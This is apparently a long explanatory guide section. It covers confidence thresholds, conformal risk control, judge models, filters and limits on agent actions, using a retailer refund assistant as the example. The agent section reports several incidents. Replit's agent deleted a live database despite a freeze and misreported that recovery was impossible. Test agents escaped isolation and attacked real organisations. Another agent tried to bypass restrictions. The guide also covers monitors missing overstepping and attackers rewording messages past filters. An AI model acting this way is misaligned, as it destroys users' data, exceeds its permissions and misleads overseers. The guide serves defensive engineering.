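The retailer first labels 1,000 past requests, as it did for its earlier test, and finds that the assistant gets 40 wrong. It then sorts the decisions by score and counts the errors above each possible threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard names for the two quantities to plot. *Coverage* is the share of answers accepted, and *selective risk* is the average loss among those accepted, which here is the error rate.

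| Lowest score accepted | Decisions accepted | Errors among them | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.97 | 400 | 3 | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 0.93 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.85 | 800 | 15 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Any | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 5.2% |

These invented figures imply an AUROC of about 0.79, higher than the averages above, so the retailer has either a good combination of signals or an easy task.

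The upper limits are one-sided. If the true error rate among accepted decisions were 2%, slightly less than 5% of samples of 600 would contain six or fewer errors. The retailer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 2%, as long as it chose the threshold before looking at these cases.

The choice of threshold depends on the cost of reading. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.93 gives staff another 200 decisions to read and removes nine errors from the accepted group. If reading a case costs $4, the retailer pays about $89 per error removed. Raising it again to 0.97 costs another $800 and removes only three more errors, at $267 each, which is more than the $200 that the assistant can pay out. So the retailer chooses 0.93, accepting 600 decisions with 6 errors and sending 400 with 34 errors to staff.

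About one in 12 of the cases staff review now contains a wrong decision, up from one in 25. Staff will miss some of these errors, so each one they catch will take more reviews than this calculation suggests. The workload will also vary from day to day, because the retailer fixes the cutoff score at 0.93 and the number of requests that reach it changes.

### Why the threshold needs fresh cases

The retailer chose a threshold of 0.93 because its results looked good, but those results may have been partly luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen from calibration data as a separate statistical question from how good the confidence score is.

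Suppose a retailer tests 20 acceptance rules, each with a true error rate of exactly 2%. Each rule has about a 5% chance of producing a sample with so few errors that its upper confidence limit falls below 2%. If the samples were independent, the chance of this happening for at least one rule would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), so a retailer that kept the best rule would often rely on a false limit. Thresholds on a single score share most of their cases, so the actual chance is lower than 64%, but it is still higher than 5%. It grows if the retailer also tries several scores and wordings of the question.

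The simplest fix is to use a *held-out set*. The retailer keeps the threshold at 0.93, labels another 1,000 requests and counts the errors again. Suppose it again accepts 600 decisions but finds nine errors. The error rate is 1.5% and the upper limit is 2.6%, so the retailer can't claim that its error rate is below 2%. Nor can it keep adjusting the threshold on this second set until it passes, because that would bring back the original problem.

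A fair threshold may fail this test too. If the true error rate is 1%, a fresh set of 600 accepted decisions has only about a 61% chance of containing six errors or fewer and so passing. With 2,000 labelled requests, which yield about 1,200 accepted decisions, the chance of passing rises to 84%. An operator with a small labelling budget should aim for an error rate well below the one it wants to prove.

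Another repair, *Learn then Test*, needs only one set of cases. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as treating the choice of a threshold as a multiple-testing problem. In the version that *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets out, the operator lists thresholds before looking at the results, tests them in that order, stops at the first failure, and uses the last one that passed. The operator can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time, however long the list is.

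If the retailer had listed the thresholds 0.97, 0.93 and 0.85 in advance, the first two would have passed the 2% limit and the third would have failed. The retailer would have had its 600/400 split with a valid limit and no second round of labelling. But if it had started at 0.99, the procedure would have stopped there, because even one error among 200 decisions is too many to establish a rate below 2%. The first threshold on the list has to accept enough cases to have a chance of passing.

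### Conformal risk control

*Conformal* methods use labelled cases to set a limit that holds without assumptions about how the model works or how its scores are distributed. *Conformal risk control* sets such a limit on an average loss. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses conformal risk control to decide when a model should abstain, counting a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention.

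The calculation is short. Let n be the number of labelled cases and k the number that are both accepted and wrong. The operator takes the loosest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit it wants. In effect, the method adds one imaginary error to allow for the next, unseen case. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 0.7%, the retailer can accept decisions as long as no more than six errors are among them, since 7/1,001 is just under 0.7%. Its threshold of 0.93 qualifies.

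This guarantee differs from the earlier upper limit in two ways. First, the 0.7% is a share of all requests, including those sent to staff. If 60% of requests are accepted, it corresponds to about 1.2% of accepted decisions. An assistant could meet any such limit by always abstaining, as *Pause and Reflect* acknowledges. Second, the guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* describes a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability and covers the error rate among the answers given. The basic method doesn't provide this because it requires a loss that can only rise as the operator accepts more answers, and the error rate among accepted answers can fall if the additional ones are mostly correct.

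Newer methods control that rate directly. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) mentions two: COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds much as the retailer did, and LEC, which rewrites the limit as a condition on averages and allows a less strict threshold. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and a second to decide how many possible answers to give for each. For a retailer that must either pay or not pay, a list of two possible answers is no more useful than passing the case to staff. The held-out set is probably the best choice for most operators, since they can use it to answer the question they care about and anyone can check the arithmetic.

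### Consistent wrong answers

If a model makes the same mistake every time, repeated sampling won't reveal it and a majority vote won't correct it. If the assistant always misreads the clause on final-sale items, all ten samples will be refusals, so agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is 0. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that entropy isn't enough by itself to decide safely which answers to accept.

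In the retailer's earlier test of 500 cases, checking agreement across the five runs would identify the 25 unstable cases. The other 475 had perfect agreement, but 10 of them were wrong, and no agreement threshold can reduce that 2.1% error rate. If the retailer used agreement alone to accept 600 out of 1,000 decisions, it would have to choose among about 950 that were tied at perfect agreement, and about 13 of the 600 would be wrong instead of 6.

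A model that misreads a clause may be sure of its reading, so its token probabilities and stated confidence can both be high when it is wrong. The labelled cases are the best place to look for these errors. Staff should read the six wrong decisions that scored above 0.93, and if four of them concern final-sale items, the retailer can send all final-sale cases to a person, whatever their score.

### When the requests change

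Held-out tests and conformal methods both assume that future requests resemble the labelled ones. Conformal methods formally require *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* also tunes its thresholds on held-out data, but claims no guarantee if the data change.

Suppose that 60 of the 600 accepted decisions concerned gifts and 3 of those were wrong, while the other 540 contained the remaining 3 errors. The error rate is 5% for gifts and about 0.6% for everything else. When gifts make up 40% of accepted decisions in December, the overall error rate rises from 1% to 2.3%, although the model, the threshold and the accuracy on each kind of request haven't changed. The retailer wouldn't see the problem in the confidence scores, because all the accepted decisions scored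 above 0.93.

A change of model or instructions has a similar effect, because a score of 0.93 from one model may not mean the same as 0.93 from another. In the tests on multimodal models, a P(true) threshold set on one benchmark also transferred to another less well than thresholds on other scores. If a certain phrase makes the assistant more confident, dishonest customers may learn to use it, and their requests will make up a growing share of the accepted group.

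A separate threshold for gifts would help, but the retailer has too few cases to set one. With 3 errors in 60 cases, the upper limit on the error rate for gifts is about 12%. Until the retailer has labelled several hundred more gift returns, it is safer to send them all to staff in December, when staff are busiest.

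## Checking outputs with rules, sources and other models

A confidence score can't expose mistakes that the model makes with full confidence. To catch them, the retailer has to compare the assistant's output with something external, such as a rule, a record, a document or another model. Exact checks written in code give the strongest evidence, followed by comparison with a source document, the verdict of a *judge model* (a model that grades another model's output), and finally a filter that classifies messages as unsafe. An operator should generally use them in that order, so that models are used only for decisions that code can't make.

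### Exact checks

The retailer has the assistant return every decision in a fixed format, with the order number, the decision and the refund amount. Ordinary software then looks up the order and checks that it belongs to this customer, that the refund is no more than the customer paid, and that the request came within 30 days of purchase. The date check would have stopped the refund for the $140 boots, which the assistant approved because it counted the 30 days from the delivery date.

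Software can also check other outputs exactly. It can recompute the totals in a report, run model-written code against tests, or look up whether a cited court case exists. A public database maintained by Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI content by November 2026, according to *GauntletScore* (2026). A lookup exposes an invented case but doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument it is cited for.

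These checks take very little computing time. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which checks model-written explanations against structured data, typically needed about 9 microseconds on one processor core to verify 14 claims. Nearly all the delay came from the model that wrote the explanation. The main work is turning a policy into rules and updating them when the policy changes. A language model can draft the rules, but Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, warns against accepting these drafts without formal validation, because a subtle flaw could undermine the whole check.

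An exact check proves only what it tests, so if the order record has the wrong purchase date, the software will reach the wrong answer too. A badly written test can also pass everything. Zhou and colleagues rejected AI-written tests that ran on made-up data, or that used the agent's own answers as the answer key and so always gave the same score.

An output may also pass because it contains nothing to check. In one *VERITYGATE* test, 24.7% of the explanations by GPT-4o mini contained no verified claim, compared with 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper recommends requiring a minimum number of verified claims, or falling back on a fixed template. The retailer could likewise reject any decision that doesn't name the policy clause it relies on.

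### Comparing claims with a source

The assistant also answers questions about the returns policy in free text. A source check splits each reply into claims, finds the relevant passage for each claim, and uses a model to decide whether the passage supports the claim. This check is needed even when the assistant has been given the right document. *GauntletScore* cites a leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that measures how often models hallucinate when they summarise a document they have been given. Rates for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

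Small models can do this work quickly. *Grounding Probes* (2026) measured averages of 60 and 81 milliseconds per response for two small detectors on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At 81 milliseconds each, 1,000 replies a day would take 81 seconds to check.

*FinGround* (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter model to check financial answers claim by claim. The model scored 91.4% on F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. It scored highest on claims about the attributes of a company or other entity (95.6%) and lowest on numerical claims (88.1%). When a number is also in a database, an exact check against the database is better.

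Numbers also cause false alarms. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) found support for 78.8% to 86.4% of claims on four benchmarks but only 66.9% on a fifth, which had short numerical answers. The paper attributes the gap to slight differences in units or data dates, which have a large effect on the score when an answer contains only two or three claims.

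Long replies, by contrast, are more likely to trigger a false alarm, because each additional claim could be wrongly flagged. If the checker passes 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in 26% of replies with six supported claims (1 − 0.95⁶).

A source check can miss a misleading reply that contains no false statement. The policy supports the reply "You can return items within 30 days", but a customer who bought a final-sale coat also needed to hear about the exception. The check also can't detect an outdated policy page. The retailer should therefore record which version of the page each reply relied on, and write a separate list of exceptions that a reply must mention.

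### Judge models

Rules and policy pages can't settle whether a torn seam is a manufacturing fault or ordinary wear, but the retailer can at least get a second opinion from a judge model. The retailer sends it the policy, the order record, the customer's message and photograph, and the assistant's decision, and asks whether the decision is right.

Operators can check outputs with a general language model or one of the new *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested both kinds on choosing the better of two answers. Five general models from 2026 cost $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgments and took about 3 to 6 seconds per judgment. Eight decision models cost $0.02 to $0.20 per 1,000 judgments and usually took less than a second for each.

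Even the most expensive of these judges would cost the retailer about $7 a day at those rates. The delay of a few seconds hardly matters for an emailed refund request, though it might in a live chat. Staff time costs far more, at $320 a day if the judge flags 80 decisions and each takes $4 of staff time to read.

### Validating a judge against human labels

The retailer already has 1,000 past requests labelled by people, and the assistant decided 40 of them wrongly. The judge grades the same 1,000 decisions without seeing the labels. The retailer must not have used these cases to write the judge's instructions. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

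| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Decision is right | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The judge is useful even though only 40% of its flags are right. Staff who read 80 flagged decisions will see 32 errors, whereas 80 decisions picked at random would contain about three.

On plain accuracy, this judge would score 94.4% and look worse than one that passed everything, which would score 96%. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a real case of this problem in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. On one set of human ratings of AI assistants' replies, always giving the same rating was right 60% of the time, more often than all three general models in their main test and one of the two decision models.

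The retailer should also validate the judge on each criterion separately. Zhou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare pairs of AI-written test suites, and its overall choice matched the majority of three experts in 39 of 40 cases. But its choice of which suite had the better plan matched the majority in only half. A judge that is good at spotting wrong sums may also be poor at deciding whether the assistant applied the right clause.

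### Correcting the error count

Suppose the retailer runs the judge on all its decisions for a month and the judge flags 8% of them. That figure is twice the true error rate of 4%. It consists of 80% of the wrong decisions (3.2% of the total) and 5% of the right ones (4.8%). Rearranging the same relationship gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

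Here the formula gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The formula corrects only the total, so the retailer still doesn't know which of the flagged decisions are wrong.

An operator who takes sensitivity and specificity figures from a research paper has to check which outcome the paper counts as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures the rate of correct answers, so it counts a correct answer as positive. Its sensitivity is therefore the specificity of a check that looks for errors, and its specificity is that check's sensitivity.

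The retailer's sensitivity and specificity are themselves uncertain estimates, as a real example shows. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked GPT-5.4 against 164 pairs with known labels before using it to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not. In that check, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 77% to 93% for sensitivity and 91% to 99% for specificity. The researchers carried this uncertainty into their final intervals by resampling both the papers and the two error rates.

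Lee and colleagues give a formula for the interval. For a month of 30,000 decisions, it gives a range of 2.1% to 6.0% for the retailer's true error rate. If the retailer treated the judge's sensitivity and specificity as exactly known, the range would be 3.6% to 4.4%, which is far too narrow.

The 1,000 human labels alone give an interval of 3.0% to 5.4%, which is narrower than the one from the judge's 30,000 verdicts. So the judge adds nothing to what the retailer knows about the period the labels came from. It helps in later months, when the retailer has no fresh labels, provided that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

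More than four-fifths of the variance in the judge-based estimate comes from the specificity, even though the sensitivity rests on only 40 cases, because false alarms can arise from 96% of all decisions. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten good and ten wrong decisions, then using the results to choose the best mix. For the retailer, the best mix is about 13 good decisions for every wrong one. Splitting its 1,000 labels evenly between the two would widen the interval.

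### When the correction fails

The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often. When J is small, the formula magnifies every error in its inputs.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for models judging answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies errors by about 11. In one comparison, Fiedler also found that applying the same sensitivity and specificity to both models gave a confident but wrong answer about which was more accurate.

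The retailer could make this mistake when it replaces the assistant's model. Suppose the new model is also wrong 4% of the time but explains its decisions in an unfamiliar style, and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 93%. The judge will flag 9.9% of decisions, and the formula, still using 95%, will give an estimated error rate of 6.6%. The retailer might reject a model that is as good as the old one. It should label a new sample of both right and wrong decisions before it compares the models.

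### What sways a judge

Lukassen and colleagues tested how AI judges react to changes that should make no difference, and subtracted how often verdicts change when the same prompt is sent twice. The best-known bias, favoring an answer because of its position, has nearly disappeared from general models. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by the 2026 models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The order of the answers still biased all eight decision models.

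Emotional tone had a much larger effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone also biased the 2026 general models. All five general models marked down the better answer when it was padded. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, produced the rewrites and may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional, so tone may not explain the whole drop. The models in these tests also only compared pairs of answers, and did not judge single decisions like the retailer's.

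The retailer can test for these effects by having the judge grade the same decision twice, once with the assistant's apologetic explanation and once with only the decision, the sum and the clause. If the verdicts often differ, the retailer should give the judge only the shorter version.

Judges also rate their own answers more highly than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues at Stanford University had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all the answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges did this, although they weren't told which model had written each answer, and telling them reduced the effect slightly. Comparing rankings of the same answer rules out differences in quality as the cause, but doesn't show whether the judge or the others were right.

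Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favor their own outputs, using criteria that software can verify. On programming tasks, they counted how often a judge said code had passed a test that it had failed. GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, so the ratio compares small numbers. Most other judges had ratios between 1 and 2.2. On a second benchmark, which tested instruction following, the effect was statistically significant for only two of twelve judges.

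A model that misunderstood a task when it wrote the code will probably misunderstand it again when it grades the code, even if it doesn't recognise the code as its own. This is a good reason for the retailer not to use the assistant's own model as the judge.

### Errors shared between models

Switching to a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

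A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same wrong answer itself. This makes weaker models look better than they are. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

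n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two kinds of prompt each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and so were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Those three judges were worth 1.4, and all made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

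Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a label is wrong, three accurate judges will all appear to make the same mistake. Wrong labels matter most for judges that are rarely wrong. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels and found little effect on the correlation, but they report this result for the ten less accurate judges.

The retailer's judge misses 8 of the 40 wrong decisions a day. Adding a second judge with the same error rates would reduce this to 1.6 if the two judges' errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, about 5 would still get past both judges. Sending staff everything that either judge flags would then catch about three more errors a day, but also add 20 false alarms.

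Even when a judge model is highly confident, it can make the same mistakes as other models. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at how three general models judged the cases that the decision model Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The general models repeated Jev's mistake in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Using Jev first and sending its uncertain cases to a general model saved money, but improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

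A second judge is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote did better than that of the three leading models on one dataset (71.3% against 68.0%) but worse on the other (91.5% against 93.3%), so the retailer has to test the combination on its own labelled cases. It can also use those cases to test giving the judge a critic's objections, as in debate.

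It should also look at which errors the judge misses. Suppose 10 of the 40 wrong decisions concern final-sale items. The judge misreads the final-sale clause as the assistant does, so it catches only 2 of those, but it catches all of the other 30. Its sensitivity is 80%. After a clearance sale, the assistant makes 30 final-sale errors a day instead of 10. The judge catches 6 of them and still catches the other 30 errors, so its sensitivity falls to 60% although the judge hasn't changed. An exact check on the final-sale field in the order record would catch every refund that the assistant wrongly approved for a final-sale item.

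### Filters and the base-rate problem

A *filter* classifies messages but doesn't assess whether a decision is correct. An input filter looks for messages the assistant shouldn't act on, such as threats or attempts to manipulate it. An output filter looks for replies customers shouldn't receive, such as one containing another customer's address. The simplest filters search for patterns, such as card numbers. Others use a small model to score each message and flag those above a threshold.

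An input filter can run at the same time as the assistant, so it delays the reply only if it takes longer than the assistant does. An output filter can't start until the assistant has written some text. If replies appear word by word, the retailer must either hold words back until the filter has checked them or accept that some customers will see part of a reply before the filter stops it.

Filters mostly look for messages that are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are bad, and a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 ordinary messages. It produces 90 true flags and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Catching all 100 bad messages would raise this to only about 9%, because the 999 false flags would remain.

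The retailer can improve the ratio in several ways. The figures below are invented:

| Approach | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Bad messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| Stricter threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% | 30 |
| Filter only the riskiest 10,000 messages, which contain 80 of the bad ones | 72 | 99 | 42% | 28 |
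| Second check on flagged messages: keeps 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones | 81 | 50 | 62% | 19 |

The second check looks best in a calculation that assumes its errors are independent of the filter's. But different models often wrongly flag the same messages. If the second check kept half the false flags, only 14% of the remaining flags would be right.

The harm done by false flags depends on how the system responds to a flag. At 1,000 messages a day, the original filter produces about 11 flags, which one person could read in an hour or so. If it blocked customers automatically, it would turn away about ten legitimate customers a day to stop one bad message. Asking a flagged customer to confirm the order number does much less harm when the filter is wrong. When an output filter flags a reply, the system can have the assistant rewrite it, then send the case to staff if the second version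 is flagged too.

The correction formula doesn't work well for such rare events. With the exact error rates, it gives the true rate of 0.1%. But if the filter flags 1.1% of ordinary messages and the retailer believes it flags 1%, the formula gives 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. The retailer would need tens of thousands of labelled ordinary messages to measure such a small difference reliably.

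### Deliberate attackers

A filter's catch rate describes its performance on the messages in its test set. The rate is likely to be lower for attackers, and may fall over time, because someone who wants an undeserved refund can change the wording after every refusal. Even if the filter catches 90% of attempts, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

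Because a judge model also reads the customer's message, text written to mislead the assistant may mislead the judge too. The retailer can limit the number of attempts per account, count flags by account instead of by message, and avoid telling customers which words triggered a refusal. It can also test the assistant, the judge and the filter together against people trying to get past all three, since testing each one separately shows little about whether a single message could get past them all. An exact check that reads only the order record isn't affected by anything the customer writes.

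## Limiting and checking the actions of agents

An output check on an agent's final answer comes too late to prevent harm from actions the agent has already taken. While settling a refund, for example, the retailer's assistant may look up orders, change records, email the customer and make a payment before it writes its final answer.

An agent's errors compound from step to step. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time and 50 steps about 61% of the time. Matt Garman, chief executive of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), made the same argument in December 2026, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. He put the success rate over 1,000 steps at about 35% with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and the exact figure is 36.8%.

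Real agents often do better than this because they notice and correct some of their mistakes. The arithmetic may still explain why operators keep tasks short. In 68% of the systems that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Some mistakes also can't be corrected. The assistant can repeat a lookup, but it can't unsend an email, and it usually can't recover money refunded to a thief's card.

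### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions that its task requires. The retailer's assistant needs to read the current customer's orders and start refunds, but it doesn't need to read other customers' orders or delete any. Restricting a function's arguments matters as much as restricting access to the function. If the payment function accepts only an order number and a sum, and always returns the money to the card that paid, no customer can persuade the assistant to send the money to another card.

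The assistant should also have its own login, so that the retailer can tell from the log which actions were the assistant's and can withdraw its access without locking out staff. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that in December 2026 AWS introduced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Sub-agents need their own identities too, because an agent with narrow permissions could otherwise hand a task to a sub-agent with broad ones.

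### Why an instruction is not a boundary

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically.

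Lemkin's instruction may have made the deletion less likely, but the agent could still delete the data because it had working access to the live database. With a separate test database, the same command would have destroyed only a copy. The retailer's test copy of its order database gives the same protection only if the test login doesn't work on the live systems. AWS now offers agents isolated versions of a live database with sensitive data masked, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*.

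AI companies have themselves left gaps when isolating agents for tests. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. An operator should therefore test the isolation, for instance by trying to make a real payment from the test environment.

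An agent can try to bypass a limit because it blocks the agent's task, even when no customer is hostile. In an AWS experiment, an agent tried to bypass restrictions to get a package while working on a software build, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*.

### Caps on spending and speed

Suppose the retailer's payment software allows at most 40 automatic refunds in any 60 minutes. At $200 each, the assistant can't pay out more than $8,000 an hour, even if a customer takes complete control of what the model writes. The retailer can rely on this limit without knowing the error rate. On an ordinary day the retailer accepts 600 decisions without review, an average of 25 an hour, so the cap leaves some room for busy periods.

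The cap applies to any 60 minutes because a count that restarted on the hour would let the assistant make 40 refunds at 10:59 and another 40 at 11:00, paying out $16,000 in two minutes. Over a whole day, an hourly cap barely reduces the possible loss, since 40 refunds an hour for 24 hours comes to $192,000, and the assistant could pay out $200,000 without the cap. The retailer also needs a daily cap, or an alarm when the assistant reaches the hourly one. If staff switch the assistant off within three hours of the alarm, the loss in those hours can't exceed $24,000. Delta Air Lines' chief architect said at the AWS conference that the airline had built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold.

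The count must also cover all the assistant's conversations together. AWS's *Temporal policies*, a documentation page on rules for agents, warns that a limit on calls applies within a single session and that a new session starts a new count. If the retailer opened a session for each customer, the assistant could issue up to 40 refunds in each of its 1,000 daily conversations. AWS offers a separate rate limit at the gateway through which agents call their tools, according to AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

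If the payment software issues a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the assistant may time out, try again and pay twice. The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each refund so that the payment software can detect a repeated attempt. The software should also refuse any refund that would bring total refunds for an order above what the customer paid.

### Actions that can be undone

Where it can, the retailer should replace permanent actions with ones that staff can reverse. The assistant can mark a record as deleted, and other software can remove it 30 days later. The assistant can also put refunds in a queue that holds each one for four hours before paying it. The hourly cap limits the queue to 160 refunds, or $32,000, and staff who discover a fault can cancel them all. Customers would hardly notice the delay, because card refunds usually take days. Backups are useful only if the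 agent has no permission to delete them.

Some actions cannot be made reversible. An email containing another customer's address does harm as soon as it arrives, so the assistant should send personal details only through fixed templates that ordinary software fills in.

### The action gate

An *action gate* is a point outside the model where software allows a proposed action, holds it for approval or refuses it. In AWS's policy service, as InfoQ (2026) describes it, the model proposes a tool call, a policy engine accepts or rejects it, and the model has no part in enforcement. The retailer's gate might work like this:

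| Proposed action | Gate's decision |
|---|---|
| Look up one of this customer's orders | Allow |
| Refund up to $200 with a confidence score of at least 0.93 | Allow |
| Refund with a lower score, or for a final-sale item | Hold for staff |
| Refund of more than $200, or more than the customer paid | Refuse |
| Anything else | Refuse |

The last row covers actions that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

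Even short rules can contain mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes an example rule as limiting refunds to "$500 or less", but its code allows only amounts under 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Mistakes with units can be more expensive. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a republished AWS post, notes that the amount in the rule has to agree with the amount in the tool. If the retailer writes its $200 limit in cents, as 20,000, and the payment function counts in dollars, the gate will allow a refund of $20,000. The retailer should try amounts just below, at and just above each limit. AWS also lets operators run a rule in a mode that only logs its decisions, so they can see what it would have blocked before they enforce it.

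Fixed rules can't always identify actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

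The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and oversteps in 20 of them. At Anthropic's rates, the system would block about 17 of the 20, miss three, and also block 40 legitimate actions, so about 30% of its blocks would be right. Three misses may be tolerable if the agent is editing files in a test environment, but not if it can delete a live database. Operators should therefore use a model's approval in addition to fixed rules, not instead of them. Asking a person to approve every action is slow, and people who see too many requests stop reading them properly, which is known as approval fatigue.

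### Reviewing whole sequences of actions

Actions that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), another republished AWS post, points out that a tool call that looks safe by itself may be harmful after the agent has read from an untrusted source. The retailer's assistant might change the delivery address on an account and then send a replacement coat there. Customers can have legitimate reasons for either request, so a gate that checked each action separately would allow both.

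AWS's policy language Cedar evaluates each request without regard to what happened before. InfoQ explains that this makes its decisions easy to audit. A newer language, Dogwood, adds rules that depend on earlier actions. One example in the documentation permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. The retailer could similarly hold any replacement that follows a change of address in the same conversation.

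These rules can only take into account what happened in the current session, and AWS limits that to the past 24 hours. To allow each customer one automatic refund every 30 days, the retailer would have to check its own payment records.

### How TRAC tracks a rule over time

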